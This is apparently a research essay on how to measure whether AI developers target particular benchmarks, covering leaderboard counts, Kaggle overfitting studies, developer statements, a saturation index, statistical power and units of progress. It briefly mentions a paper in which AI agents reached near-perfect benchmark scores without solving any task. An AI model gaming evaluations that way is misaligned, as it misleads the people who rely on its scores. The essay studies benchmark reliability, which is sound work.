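By mid-November 2024, Verified had caught up with Lite at 41 entries each. Submissions to Lite then fell, and its latest entry dated from June 2025. Companies had probably moved to Verified because it was the version that customers and rivals were watching. Both versions contain bugs from the same collection, so the drop doesn't mean that companies lost interest in fixing bugs.

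A public leaderboard also doesn't show most of the work behind each entry. Because anyone can download SWE-bench, a team can run it a thousand times on its own computers, keep the changes that help and submit once. If the organiser keeps the answers secret and grades every attempt itself, it will have a record of all thousand, which is much closer to a count of hill-climbing steps, although developers can still practise on imitations of the test. Organisers don't always publish such records, and Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) has let companies test private versions of their models before release.

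### Repeated submissions and overfitting on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, does publish these records. In a typical contest, all contestants get the same test questions without answers and submit predictions as often as the rules allow. Kaggle secretly divides the questions into two parts. Contestants see their score on the public part after each submission, but they don't see their score on the private part, which decides the winner, until the contest ends.

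Comparing public and private leaderboard scores is a way to check for overfitting to the test, where repeated attempts fit the quirks of particular questions without improving performance on new ones. Overfitting would make public scores higher than private ones. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each.

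The study found very little overfitting. In the most popular contest scored by accuracy, the public and private scores of about 35,000 submissions were nearly the same. In another, with about 25,000 submissions, the public scores of the top tenth were about one percentage point too high. Five of the 34 accuracy contests had large average gaps between public and private scores, but their test sets were unusual. One had only 90 public examples, another used brain recordings from just seven people, and a third did not split its data at random.

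Later work mostly agrees. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), which argues for using contests to test AI, describes the lack of overfitting as surprising. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) covers a related case, in which software tries many settings for a model and keeps the one that does best on a validation set. About 60% of these runs showed no overfitting to that set, but the other 40% or so showed some.

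A large number of submissions is therefore not in itself a sign that scores are inflated. On Kaggle, people who repeatedly tried to raise a score mostly got better at the task. But the public and private questions usually came from the same source, so comparing scores on the two sets can't show whether the improvement carried over to different data. The comparison measures part of the score effect's quality, but not the ability effect.

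The result may not apply fully to today's language models either. Kaggle contestants received only a score, while AI developers can often read a benchmark's questions and may have accidentally trained on its answers. Modern benchmarks can also be small. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500.

### How the counts compare

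Delay here means the time between a developer starting to target a benchmark and the count going up. The delays and the ease of manipulation are rough judgements.

| Count | Who produces it | Delay | Main bias | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Authors of papers, mostly academics | Months to years | Famous authors; mentions without any testing | Moderate, since each citation needs a paper |
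| GitHub stars | Anyone with an account | Days to months | Publicity | Easy |
| Published results, as in Papers with Code | Researchers who ran the benchmark | Months | Missing papers, especially those with poor results | Moderate, since each result needs a paper |
| Public leaderboard entries | Mostly companies and universities | Weeks to months | Outsiders' tools; one team entering many models | Easy, by entering many variants |
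| Attempts on a hidden test | Anyone the organiser admits | Days to weeks | Practice elsewhere leaves no record | Moderate, if the organiser limits attempts |

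## What developers say and what their records show

Launch tables, citations and leaderboard entries show that somebody took an interest in a benchmark, but not whether a developer set out to raise scores on it. The most direct evidence of that intent comes from what developers and their employees say, and from internal documents that reach journalists. This evidence is scarce, and most of it comes from people who care how their company looks.

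### What employees have said

In 2025 the founder of a security company complained in an online forum that new models kept scoring higher on benchmarks but hardly got better at finding flaws in real software, and wondered whether AI companies were cheating. A Google DeepMind employee replied that "we do hill climb on notable benchmarks" and that some overfitting was likely at Google and other companies, especially on Chatbot Arena.

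The same employee wrote that Google DeepMind takes cheating very seriously and has several defences to keep test questions out of its training data. The defences can't catch everything, because papers and blog posts sometimes quote test questions without marking them. When another reader asked whom the employee meant by "we", the employee said they did not work on the early, bulk stage of training, but had looked into an accusation of contamination the year before by reading the company's documentation and talking to the lead engineer.

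The two parts of this account are compatible, because hill-climbing doesn't require training on the test questions. The admission about hill-climbing is fairly credible, since it makes the employee's own company look worse. But the employee named only Chatbot Arena and didn't say how many people did this work or for how long.

An OpenAI employee's comment from 2026 is more detailed but has less to do with targeting. It came in a discussion of a paper that reported near-perfect scores on several benchmarks for AI agents, obtained without solving a single task. One reader said that AI companies want advertising copy, not legitimate benchmarks. The employee replied that OpenAI blocks web searches that could turn up answers, closes loopholes and reads models' outputs to catch unexpected tricks, although it could report higher scores if it didn't. A company could also inflate its results by testing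 100 saved versions of a model or by secretly tuning the prompts, but the employee described what they had seen inside OpenAI as mostly trustworthy. They conceded that testing several models always introduces a little bias.

The comment is only about how OpenAI reports its scores. A company could spend a year training a model to do well on a benchmark and still report the result honestly, so the comment is not a denial of targeting.

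### Cases that involve a particular benchmark

The strongest evidence of intent concerns xAI. In July 2025, Business Insider reported, based on internal documents, that xAI had hired contractors through a platform owned by Scale AI to help its model Grok climb the rankings of WebDev Arena. On that site, users compare web pages built by two models and vote for the better one. The documents identify the benchmark, the goal and the people doing the work, which no launch table does. They don't show how much of xAI's total effort went into this project or how far it raised Grok's rank.

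When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said it had "optimized somewhat less" for competition problems in mathematics and computer science, and had shifted its focus to tasks that businesses actually use models for. Anthropic didn't say it had stopped optimizing for competition problems, and it didn't name a benchmark. The statement also gives a flattering explanation for any disappointing mathematics score. Comparisons between developers are needed to tell whether Claude models really do worse on such problems.

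The o3 case involves ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, publishes some puzzles for training and holds others back for testing. In December 2024 it reported that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on held-back puzzles within its cost limit, and that OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles. The rules allow that, and an OpenAI researcher said the puzzles were only a tiny part of the training data.

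When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize tested it again. The best result it published for the released model was 53%, about 23 points below the earlier version's. ARC Prize said OpenAI had confirmed that the released model had not trained on any ARC-AGI puzzles. But this model also used less computing power and OpenAI had adjusted it for chat, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on the puzzles.

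OpenAI's involvement with FrontierMath, which it funded, is harder to interpret. Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, confirming that OpenAI had the dataset and had run its own test of o3 on it. At that point Epoch AI had not yet verified the 25% score that OpenAI reported. OpenAI could have hill-climbed on the problems, but having them isn't by itself evidence that it did. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* later called for benchmark makers to disclose who funds them and who can see the data, and to put the terms of use in writing. Such agreements would give researchers a dated record of what each developer could have done with a benchmark.

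### A scale from 0 to 4

A researcher has to turn this evidence into data before comparing it with progress, for example by assigning a code to each combination of developer, model and benchmark.

| Code | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer says it did not work on this benchmark, or that it gave such tasks lower priority |
| 1 | The developer ran the benchmark during development, with no sign that the scores led to changes |
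| 2 | The developer says it works to raise scores on a group of benchmarks that probably includes this one |
| 3 | A statement or document shows that the developer tried to raise the score on this benchmark |
| 4 | A statement or document shows that the developer trained the model on tasks like those in the benchmark |
| No code | The developer has said nothing relevant, and no records are public |

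The cases above would receive these codes:

| Developer and model | Benchmark | Code | Source | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok | WebDev Arena | 4 | Internal documents, through Business Insider | Size of the project |
| OpenAI, o3 preview | ARC-AGI | 4 | OpenAI, through ARC Prize | The puzzles were a tiny part of the training data |
| OpenAI, released o3 | ARC-AGI | 0 | OpenAI, through ARC Prize | Not training on the puzzles doesn't rule out other targeting |
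| Google DeepMind, Gemini | Chatbot Arena | 3 | Employee's comment | No detail about the work |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini | Other well-known benchmarks | 2 | Employee's comment | "Notable" could mean five benchmarks or fifty |
| OpenAI, o3 | FrontierMath | 1 | Epoch AI's lead mathematician | OpenAI may have done more than test the model |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Competition problems | 0 | Launch announcement | "Somewhat less" could still be a lot |

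The OpenAI employee's comment about reporting gets no code.

These codes rank how specific the evidence is, not how much work the developer did. The o3 preview gets a 4 because of a tiny part of its training data, while a company that spent a year choosing its data mixtures by their AIME scores would get only a 3. A researcher shouldn't treat a 4 as twice the effort of a 2, and should record the size of the effort separately whenever a source gives it, in money, working hours or share of training data. It would also be sensible to check whether the results change when codes 3 and 4 are merged.

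Two raters should code each case independently, because many of these decisions are debatable. For example, a rater could reasonably give Claude 3.7 Sonnet no code, since Anthropic mentioned a type of problem rather than a benchmark. The raters should not know how much the scores rose, or they may read more intent into a vague remark about a model that did well.

Agreement between raters is usually reported over all cases, which can hide a lot of disagreement about the cases with evidence. Suppose two raters examine 100 combinations, 80 of which have no statement or record. If the raters agree on all 80 but on only 10 of the other 20, their overall agreement is 90%, but their agreement on the cases with something to interpret is only 50%. If each rater used the five codes equally often in those 20 cases, they would agree on about 20% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement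 beyond chance, would then be (0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.375 for those cases, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That is too low to rely on, so the raters would need clearer rules. The study should also report agreement separately for cases with evidence.

### When developers say nothing

Most combinations of developer and benchmark will have no code, and counting them as 0 would be a mistake. Companies rarely describe their training data, and they don't routinely disclose even problems that affect their published scores. *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End* (Heiner, 2026) describes a test by Surge AI, a company that sells training data. Surge AI compared how much a Claude Opus model had memorised of SWE-bench Verified with how much it had memorised of the rest of the same software projects, and found clear evidence that it had memorised the benchmark. Anthropic's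 model card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives a SWE-bench score without mentioning this. But Heiner, who works for Surge AI, says the whole industry is out of the habit of making such disclosures, so we can infer little about Anthropic in particular from the omission.

Memorisation isn't evidence of intent either, as a dispute over *canary strings* illustrates. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the idea in 2022. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce BIG-bench's string, so text containing it got into their training data.

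The string also appears in blog posts about testing AI, so a model could have learned it without training on benchmark data. Dave Orr, a product manager for AI at Google, confirmed that the company chooses not to filter by canary string and looks for benchmark text in other ways. The post argues that these methods are weaker, but a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that they are stronger because they can catch a test question copied without the string. The result for Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to explain, since Anthropic's public statements often strongly imply that the company does filter by canary string. A faulty filter would explain the result as well as a deliberate choice not to filter would.

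If a developer never has access to a test, that is good evidence that it did not target the test. Google DeepMind (2026) announced an arrangement in which outside organisations, including the Singapore AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks. Cryptography prevents anyone from using the questions to prepare later models. A code of 0 would be much safer here than one that relies on a company's word. However, the company could still train on similar tasks, and benchmarks that nobody can practise on directly are unusual in launch tables.

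### Reasons to deny it or boast about it

*More than Marketing?* notes that developers publicise benchmark scores as signs of quality. A score looks more impressive if it comes from a generally better model, so developers have a reason to deny working specifically on the benchmark. They also have reasons to accuse rivals of chasing scores, or to say that they have stopped doing so themselves. In *Import AI 411*, Jack Clark (2025) called Chatbot Arena scores a "PR metric" that developers compete to raise. He is probably right, but he co-founded Anthropic, which competes with the companies involved.

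Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar point that spring. He said that benchmarks such as Chatbot Arena are often skewed towards uses that ordinary people don't have, and that over the past year Meta had tried to steer its models by what users of its own products value (quoted in Willison, 2025). A rater who saw only this statement might give Meta a 0 for Chatbot Arena. But Willison also reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. The coding rules should give more weight to what a company did than to its account of its priorities, especially when that account comes after bad publicity.

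A self-serving statement can still be true. Anthropic may really have put less work into competition problems, and by saying so at the launch it at least committed itself to a description that outsiders could check. An admission that hurts the speaker, such as the Google DeepMind employee's remark about overfitting, deserves more trust than a denial or a boast. A study could record whether each statement helped or hurt the company and repeat its analysis with only the statements that hurt the company.

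Timing causes a more serious problem, as it does with launch tables, because evidence of targeting may come out mainly after a model does well. Suppose developers target 20 benchmarks and ignore another 20, and scores rise sharply on ten in each group, so targeting has no effect. Because companies boast or journalists investigate, evidence of targeting becomes public for eight of the ten targeted benchmarks with sharp rises, but for only two of the ten targeted benchmarks without them. A researcher who treats every benchmark without public evidence as untargeted will find sharp rises on 80% of the "targeted" benchmarks (8 of 10) and 40% of the rest (12 of 30). Targeting will then appear to double the chance of a sharp rise.

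Leaving out the silent cases wouldn't solve this, because the remaining ones would still include too many successes. As with launch mentions, using only evidence from before the score was known would help. For a leaked document, the relevant date is when it was written, not when the news story appeared. xAI's instructions to its contractors would qualify if they came before the result being studied, even if the public learned of them afterwards. Scandals can distort the sample in a similar way, since journalists have more reason to investigate a company whose model did suspiciously well, or one with a famous owner.

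### Spending on training environments

Developers' spending might be a better guide than their statements to how strongly they target a benchmark. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that a grader rewards. A training *environment* supplies the tasks, the grader and the software in which the model works. SWE-bench Verified has the same three parts, so a company that wanted a higher score on it could buy environments built the same way.

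The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, pointed to xAI's announcement that it had increased its computing power for reinforcement learning tenfold with Grok 4. Neither figure is tied to a benchmark, and commercial demand could explain both.

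Some products on the market do have a clear connection to a benchmark. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on professional work such as writing reports and preparing spreadsheets. Snorkel AI's *Grok 4.5 testing results* describes GDPval+, a dataset in which experts in many occupations write such tasks and produce the finished documents. Snorkel AI offers it for training and evaluating models. If a developer trained on GDPval+ and the purchase became public, the developer would get a 4 for GDPval.

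Selling the same kind of data for training and evaluation could also distort comparisons. On a sample of about 2,000 GDPval+ tasks, Grok 4.5 passed 29%, GPT 5.5 passed 22% and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 21%. Any developer that had trained on other tasks from the collection would have had an advantage. Grok also ran in its developer's own scaffold, at the developer's request, while the other two models ran in one that Snorkel AI describes as tuned for GDPval-style tasks. An outsider could not tell from the pass rates alone how much of the gap came from such training or from the different scaffolds.

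Total spending is a poor measure of targeting intensity unless the researcher also knows what the tasks cost. Heiner estimates that 1,000 difficult coding tasks would each take 60 hours from engineers who cost $500,000 a year, for a total of about $15 million, or $15,000 per task. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 67,000 tasks. The estimate may be high, because Surge AI sells expensive expert work. Simpler tasks cost far less, so a company could spend ten times as much on coding as on arithmetic and still get fewer coding tasks than arithmetic tasks. Total spending also leaves out environments that the company builds itself.

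The most useful record would be a list of the tasks a developer bought, with dates, quantities and descriptions detailed enough to match them to benchmarks. Companies keep these lists private, but contractors and vendors see parts of them, which is how the xAI project became public. A purchase order is written before the training it pays for, so unlike a launch statement, it can't have been written to explain the resulting score.

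## Comparing progress on benchmarks with more and less attention

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) came closest to a dose-response comparison in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, which studied saturation in 60 benchmarks. A benchmark is *saturated* when its scores no longer separate the best models. After adjusting for benchmark age, they found no significant link between attention and saturation. This is only weak evidence that targeting has no effect, because saturation is a poor measure of how fast scores rose and 60 benchmarks are too few to reveal a moderate effect.

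### How the researchers chose 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues read 61 model cards and technical reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. These documents contained results on 190 benchmarks. The researchers kept only those that appeared in at least five documents, used only text, and had a clear scoring method and a reasonably current leaderboard. They also searched highly cited papers and found only two benchmarks that were not in the documents. They then added others to fill gaps, such as tests in languages other than English. The final 60 benchmarks were between 1 and 114 months old.

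The five-document rule removes most of the neglected benchmarks that a dose-response comparison needs. If attention and progress had a correlation of 0.35 across all benchmarks, and the rule halved the standard deviation of attention, the correlation among the remaining benchmarks would be only about 0.18, even though the effect of attention had not changed.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues give each benchmark a number between 0 and 1. For MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the calculation goes as follows:

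1. Take the five best scores. The top model had 99.2% and the fifth had 98.2%, a gap of 0.010.
2. Estimate how far chance could move that gap. The usual standard error of a score s on n questions is √(s(1 − s)/n), but the researchers replace n with √n, so 500 questions count as about 22. The standard error of the gap is then √((0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018)/22.4) = 0.034.
3. Divide the gap by its standard error: R = 0.010/0.034 = 0.30.
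4. Calculate the index, S = exp(−R²) = 0.92.

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its error, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The researchers call values of at least 0.7 "high" and values of at least 0.9 "very high". Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Humanity's Last Exam, where 11.4 points separated the first and fifth models, had an index of 0.22.

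The researchers chose √n so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results, but this choice greatly affects individual benchmarks. If they had used n instead, the index for MATH-500, with its 500 questions, would have dropped from 0.92 to 0.14, which they call "low". Only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category under this change. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions, so comparisons that use only the order are safer than statements about how many benchmarks are saturated.

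### Why saturation is a poor measure of progress

The index describes a benchmark's state on one date, so a benchmark whose best score went from 10% to 95% in six months can have the same index as one that took six years. Adjusting for age helps somewhat, because a young saturated benchmark must have changed quickly if its early scores were low and well spread out. But the adjustment can't distinguish between two benchmarks of the same age if one saturated years ago and the other saturated last month.

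The index can be high even without progress. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as a tight cluster of top models close to the highest attainable score, but their formula measures only how tightly the models cluster, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions, has an index of 0.99 although the best models scored only about 79% on it. A 500-question benchmark would have an index of 0.97 if the five best models all scored between 4% and 5%. The researchers call this stagnation and recognise that the index can't always distinguish it from saturation.

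Successful targeting could also lower the index. Suppose the five best models score between 80% and 81% on 500 questions, which gives an index of 0.99. If one developer then targets the benchmark and raises the leading model's score to 95% while the other four scores stay the same, the best score rises by 14 points but the index falls to 0.09. The index would rise again only once rivals caught up. A study of targeting should therefore use the change in scores over a fixed period.

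### Attention and saturation

In the raw data, benchmarks with more citations tended to be more saturated. Akhtar and colleagues then adjusted for the benchmarks' age and also looked at how fast citations were growing and how often benchmarks appeared in developers' documents. The correlations and p-values in the table are theirs. The intervals are approximate and assume that each calculation used all 60 benchmarks.

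| Measure of attention | Correlation with saturation | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0.22 | 0.12 | −0.04 to 0.45 |
| Growth in citations | 0.13 | 0.37 | −0.13 to 0.37 |
| Appearances in developers' documents | 0.05 | 0.73 | −0.21 to 0.30 |

The p-value of 0.12 means that a correlation at least this far from zero would appear by chance about 12% of the time if citations and saturation were unrelated. The interval comes from transforming the correlation r into ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adding and subtracting 1.96/√(60 − 3) = 0.26, and transforming both results back. The p-values for citations and citation growth fit a sample of about 50 better than one of 60, perhaps because some citation data was missing. With 50 benchmarks, the interval for citations would be slightly wider, from −0.06 to 0.47.

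The interval for citations includes both zero and a fairly strong relationship. The result for developers' documents is more informative, because its interval extends only to 0.30 and these documents come from the companies that would do the targeting. However, the five-document rule restricted the range of this measure, so one would expect a weak correlation even if the link were stronger among all benchmarks.

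In slides from June 2026, also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) conclude that "cumulative exposure, not visibility, drives convergence". This is too strong, because a correlation can be statistically insignificant without being zero. The paper, however, acknowledges that the analysis does not identify the cause.

### What age and test size explain

Akhtar and colleagues also fitted one regression that included all their explanations: age, number of test questions, attention, whether the test was public, answer format, languages, how the makers wrote the questions, and known faults. Age and number of questions had the most consistent effects. The measures of attention contributed a little, but their effects did not persist once the model included age.

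The regression accounted for about 88% of the variation in the index, but with this many predictors and combinations of them, a model can fit 60 benchmarks closely and still predict new ones badly. The effect of test size is also partly built into the index, because the formula includes the number of questions. If MATH-500 had 5,000 questions and the same scores, its index would be 0.76 instead of 0.92.

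Age is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that older benchmarks are more saturated because developers have optimised against them for longer. If so, age is partly a measure of targeting, and adjusting for it removes some of targeting's effect from the estimate. For example, if ten engineers work on one benchmark for a year and ten work on an older one for five years, the older one receives five times as much work, but an analysis that adjusts for age will attribute the resulting difference in saturation to age.

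But older benchmarks were written for weaker systems, and models have had more years of general improvement since then. These benchmarks would probably be more saturated even if no developer had targeted them, so leaving age out would exaggerate the effect of targeting. The relationship with age was not very strong. The average index was 0.51 for benchmarks up to two years old, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for those over five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. A better solution is to compare all the benchmarks over the same six or twelve months, taking into account their scores at the start.

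### Public and private tests

The researchers expected public benchmarks to saturate faster than private ones, whose questions or answers developers can't see, but found no meaningful difference. If scores really do rise as fast on private benchmarks as on public ones, leaked questions are unlikely to explain most of the rise, though developers could still train models on similar tasks.

However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. With groups of 56 and four, a study would usually detect only a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. If the index has a standard deviation of 0.35, a difference that large would be an average of 0.55 for public benchmarks and roughly 0.05 for private ones. Keeping a test private could therefore slow saturation a great deal without this comparison detecting it.

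### How large an effect 60 benchmarks can reveal

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study gets a significant result when the effect it tests for is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With 60 benchmarks and the usual 5% significance threshold, a study has 80% power only if the true correlation is at least about 0.35. If the true correlation were 0.22, as estimated for citations, the study would have about a 40% chance of detecting it and would need around 160 benchmarks to reach 80% power.

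A correlation of 0.35 could correspond to an effect large enough to matter. Suppose the standard deviation of yearly gains across benchmarks is 15 points. A benchmark one standard deviation above average in attention would gain about 5 points more per year than an average one (0.35 × 15). Most of the variation between benchmarks would still come from other things, such as how hard their questions are.

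The 60 benchmarks also overlap, which probably reduces the study's statistical power further. Six of them are MMLU or versions of it, including a harder one, a corrected one and translations. A lucky guess about one of these is likely to be right about the others, so together they provide less evidence than six independent tests would. If overlap left the equivalent of 40 independent benchmarks, the smallest correlation the study could usually detect would rise to about 0.43.

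Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of a related kind of overlap in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, most of them for AI agents, using two different scaffolds for each model. A single general ability explained most of the variation in scores. They picked 12 benchmarks, and each of the other 42 ranked the models similarly to at least one of those 12, with a rank correlation of 0.7 or more. Similar rankings don't imply equal progress, but they suggest that adding more benchmarks of the same kind would help less than the increase in their number implies.

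### Errors in the proxy

Errors in a proxy make a real relationship look weaker. The *reliability* of a proxy is the share of its variation that reflects the thing it stands for. If citations had a reliability of 0.4 as a measure of targeting, 40% of the differences between benchmarks' citation counts would reflect differences in targeting, and the rest would come from things like famous authors. When those errors have nothing to do with progress, the correlation that a study finds is, on average,

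true correlation × √reliability.

A true correlation of 0.35 would therefore appear as 0.35 × √0.4 = 0.22. This equals the figure for citations, but a true correlation of zero could also have produced that figure by chance.

Nobody knows how reliable these proxies are. Chu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 between citations and stars, which would imply a reliability of about 0.47 if the two counts had only targeting in common. Both probably reflect fame as well, so a reliability of 0.4 is not especially pessimistic. Errors in the measure of progress weaken the relationship in the same way. If that measure had a reliability of 0.7, the correlation of 0.35 would fall to 0.19.

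A researcher can reverse the calculation by dividing the observed correlation by √0.4, but this doesn't make up for a small sample. The interval for citations, −0.04 to 0.45, would become −0.06 to 0.71. The estimate and its uncertainty would grow by the same factor.

### Combining several proxies

Averaging proxies helps when their errors have different causes. A famous author raises a benchmark's citations and a bulk discount affects how many tasks a developer buys from a vendor, but neither affects both proxies. To combine the proxies, a researcher would standardize each one by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, then average the results for each benchmark. Researchers usually take logarithms of very uneven counts before standardizing them.

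If k proxies each have reliability r and their errors are unrelated, their average has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). For four proxies with a reliability of 0.4, this is 1.6/2.2 = 0.73. The table shows the correlation a study would find if the true correlation were 0.35, and how many benchmarks it would need for 80% power. In the last two columns, half of each proxy's error comes from something that affects all the proxies, such as publicity.

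| Proxies averaged | Correlation, unrelated errors | Benchmarks needed | Correlation, half of error shared | Benchmarks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 160 | 0.22 | 160 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 110 | 0.24 | 130 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 90 | 0.25 | 120 |

When proxies share errors, adding more of them soon stops helping. Even with an unlimited number, the correlation would reach only 0.26. The shared error also makes the proxies correlate with each other, which can make them look more reliable than they are. In this example, any two proxies would have a correlation of 0.7, so the standard formula would put the reliability of four at 0.90. The true figure would be 0.52, because much of the variation they share comes from publicity.

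Shared errors do more harm if they are related to progress. For example, a company might publicise a benchmark because its new model did well on it, which would increase launch mentions, stars and citations. Averaging the three would reduce their separate errors, so the average would measure publicity more accurately and correlate more strongly with progress, even if targeting had no effect. Three proxies that depend on publicity are therefore less useful than one of them combined with, say, dated purchase records and the number of attempts on a hidden test.

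### Choosing a unit of progress

Researchers also have to decide what counts as faster progress. Percentage points are easy to understand, but a rise from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the remaining failures, while a rise from 90% to 95% removes half of them. Statisticians often use *log-odds* instead. For a success rate p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 2.9 at 95%. On this scale, the rise from 90% to 95% is almost four times as large as the rise from 50% to 55%.

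Three well-known benchmarks show how much the choice matters. Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced Humanity's Last Exam and reported a best score of 8% in January 2025. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real paid freelance projects, and the best agent's work was at least as good as a professional's on 2.5% of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports later scores of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of problems, the best score rose from about 5% at launch to 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

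| Benchmark | Change in best score | Months | Points per month | Log-odds per month | Monthly fall in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) to 74.2% (November 2026) | 22 | 3.0 | 0.16 | 5.6% |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) to 41.3% (November 2026) | 13 | 3.0 | 0.25 | 3.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) to 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 | 6.6 | 0.47 | 23% |

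For Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the log-odds rose from ln(0.08/0.92) = −2.44 to ln(0.742/0.258) = 1.06 over 22 months, which is 3.50 in total, or 0.16 per month. The last column gives the average percentage by which the share of failed tasks fell each month.

FrontierMath progressed fastest in every unit, but the order of the other two benchmarks depends on the unit. Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index gained the same number of points per month. In log-odds, the Remote Labor Index progressed about 60% faster because it started closer to zero, where a few points change the odds a lot. Measured by failure rate, Humanity's Last Exam progressed faster. If developers had targeted one of these two much more than the other, whether targeting seemed to help would depend on the unit.

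No unit is correct for every purpose. Log-odds make the most sense if the chance of solving a task depends on the difference between a model's ability and the task's difficulty, as it does in many statistical models of exams. Even then, the average over a benchmark depends on its mix of tasks. If 60 of its 300 problems need the same technique, a model that learns it gains 20 points from one new skill. Researchers should choose the unit before looking at the results and report whether another unit changes the conclusion.

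### Differences in test conditions

The start and end scores in the table also come from different conditions. Phan and colleagues tested models without tools, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. A web page also called *Humanity's Last Exam* reports both results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution, a difference of 0.33 in log-odds. If tools helped Claude Fable 5.2 by the same amount, they account for about a tenth of the total rise, and the monthly rate without them would be 0.14.

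Wrong answer keys have the opposite effect. Experts disputed close to 15% of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam when its makers audited it. If 15% of the questions were impossible to get right, a score of 74.2% would be 87% of the highest attainable score, and the rate would be 0.19 per month. Such faults are common in difficult benchmarks. Shi and colleagues rejected roughly a third of their hardest candidate tasks because the tasks were broken, for instance because the grader checked for wording that the instructions never mentioned.

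The two FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the problem set, since GPT-6 Astra was tested on the revised version of Tier 4. The revision may have removed faulty problems, which would raise scores without any change in the models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the result from 97.6% to 98%, which adds 0.19 to the log-odds, about as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. OpenAI also reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and the log-odds of a perfect score are infinite. A study that uses log-odds needs a rule for such cases, for example adding half a success and half a failure to every result.

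The rate for the Remote Labor Index is more sensitive to error in the starting score than in the later one. If the best agent had initially succeeded on 1.5% of the projects rather than 2.5%, the rate would be 0.29 per month instead of 0.25. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark, reported the first score, and Anthropic reported the second for its own model at a high effort setting. The rates in the table also cover different periods, and models may have improved faster in 2026 than in 2025.

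### Separating targeted progress from general progress

A general ability explains so much of the variation in scores that most of the rise on any benchmark may have little to do with that benchmark in particular. A researcher could try to subtract the general part of the rise using Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an overall value of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

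The researcher would use earlier models to estimate the benchmark score that usually goes with each value of the index. If a new model's index predicts 60% and the model scores 70%, its score is 10 percentage points, or 0.44 in log-odds, above expectation. The researcher would then test whether scores exceed expectations by more on the benchmarks that developers target more. This method also adjusts for much of the difference between periods of fast and slow progress.

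A weakness of this method is that the index is itself made of benchmarks that developers may target. If they target most of them, the index will also rise, and the subtraction will remove part of the effect. Researchers should at least exclude the benchmark being studied and closely related ones from the index when calculating the expected score. A single index also doesn't show differences between fields. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. These gaps might come from targeting or from a company's broader decision to invest in a field.

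Collecting suitable data is feasible. Shi and colleagues compiled the best score at publication and the best current score for 39 benchmarks, and dividing each gain by the time since publication would give a rough speed of progress. Measuring progress over a fixed period would require more data, and only about half of the benchmarks that Ott and colleagues catalogued have results from three or more dates. Grouping benchmarks by task would help somewhat, because 62% of tasks have that many results, according to a table from Ott and colleagues that appears in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026).

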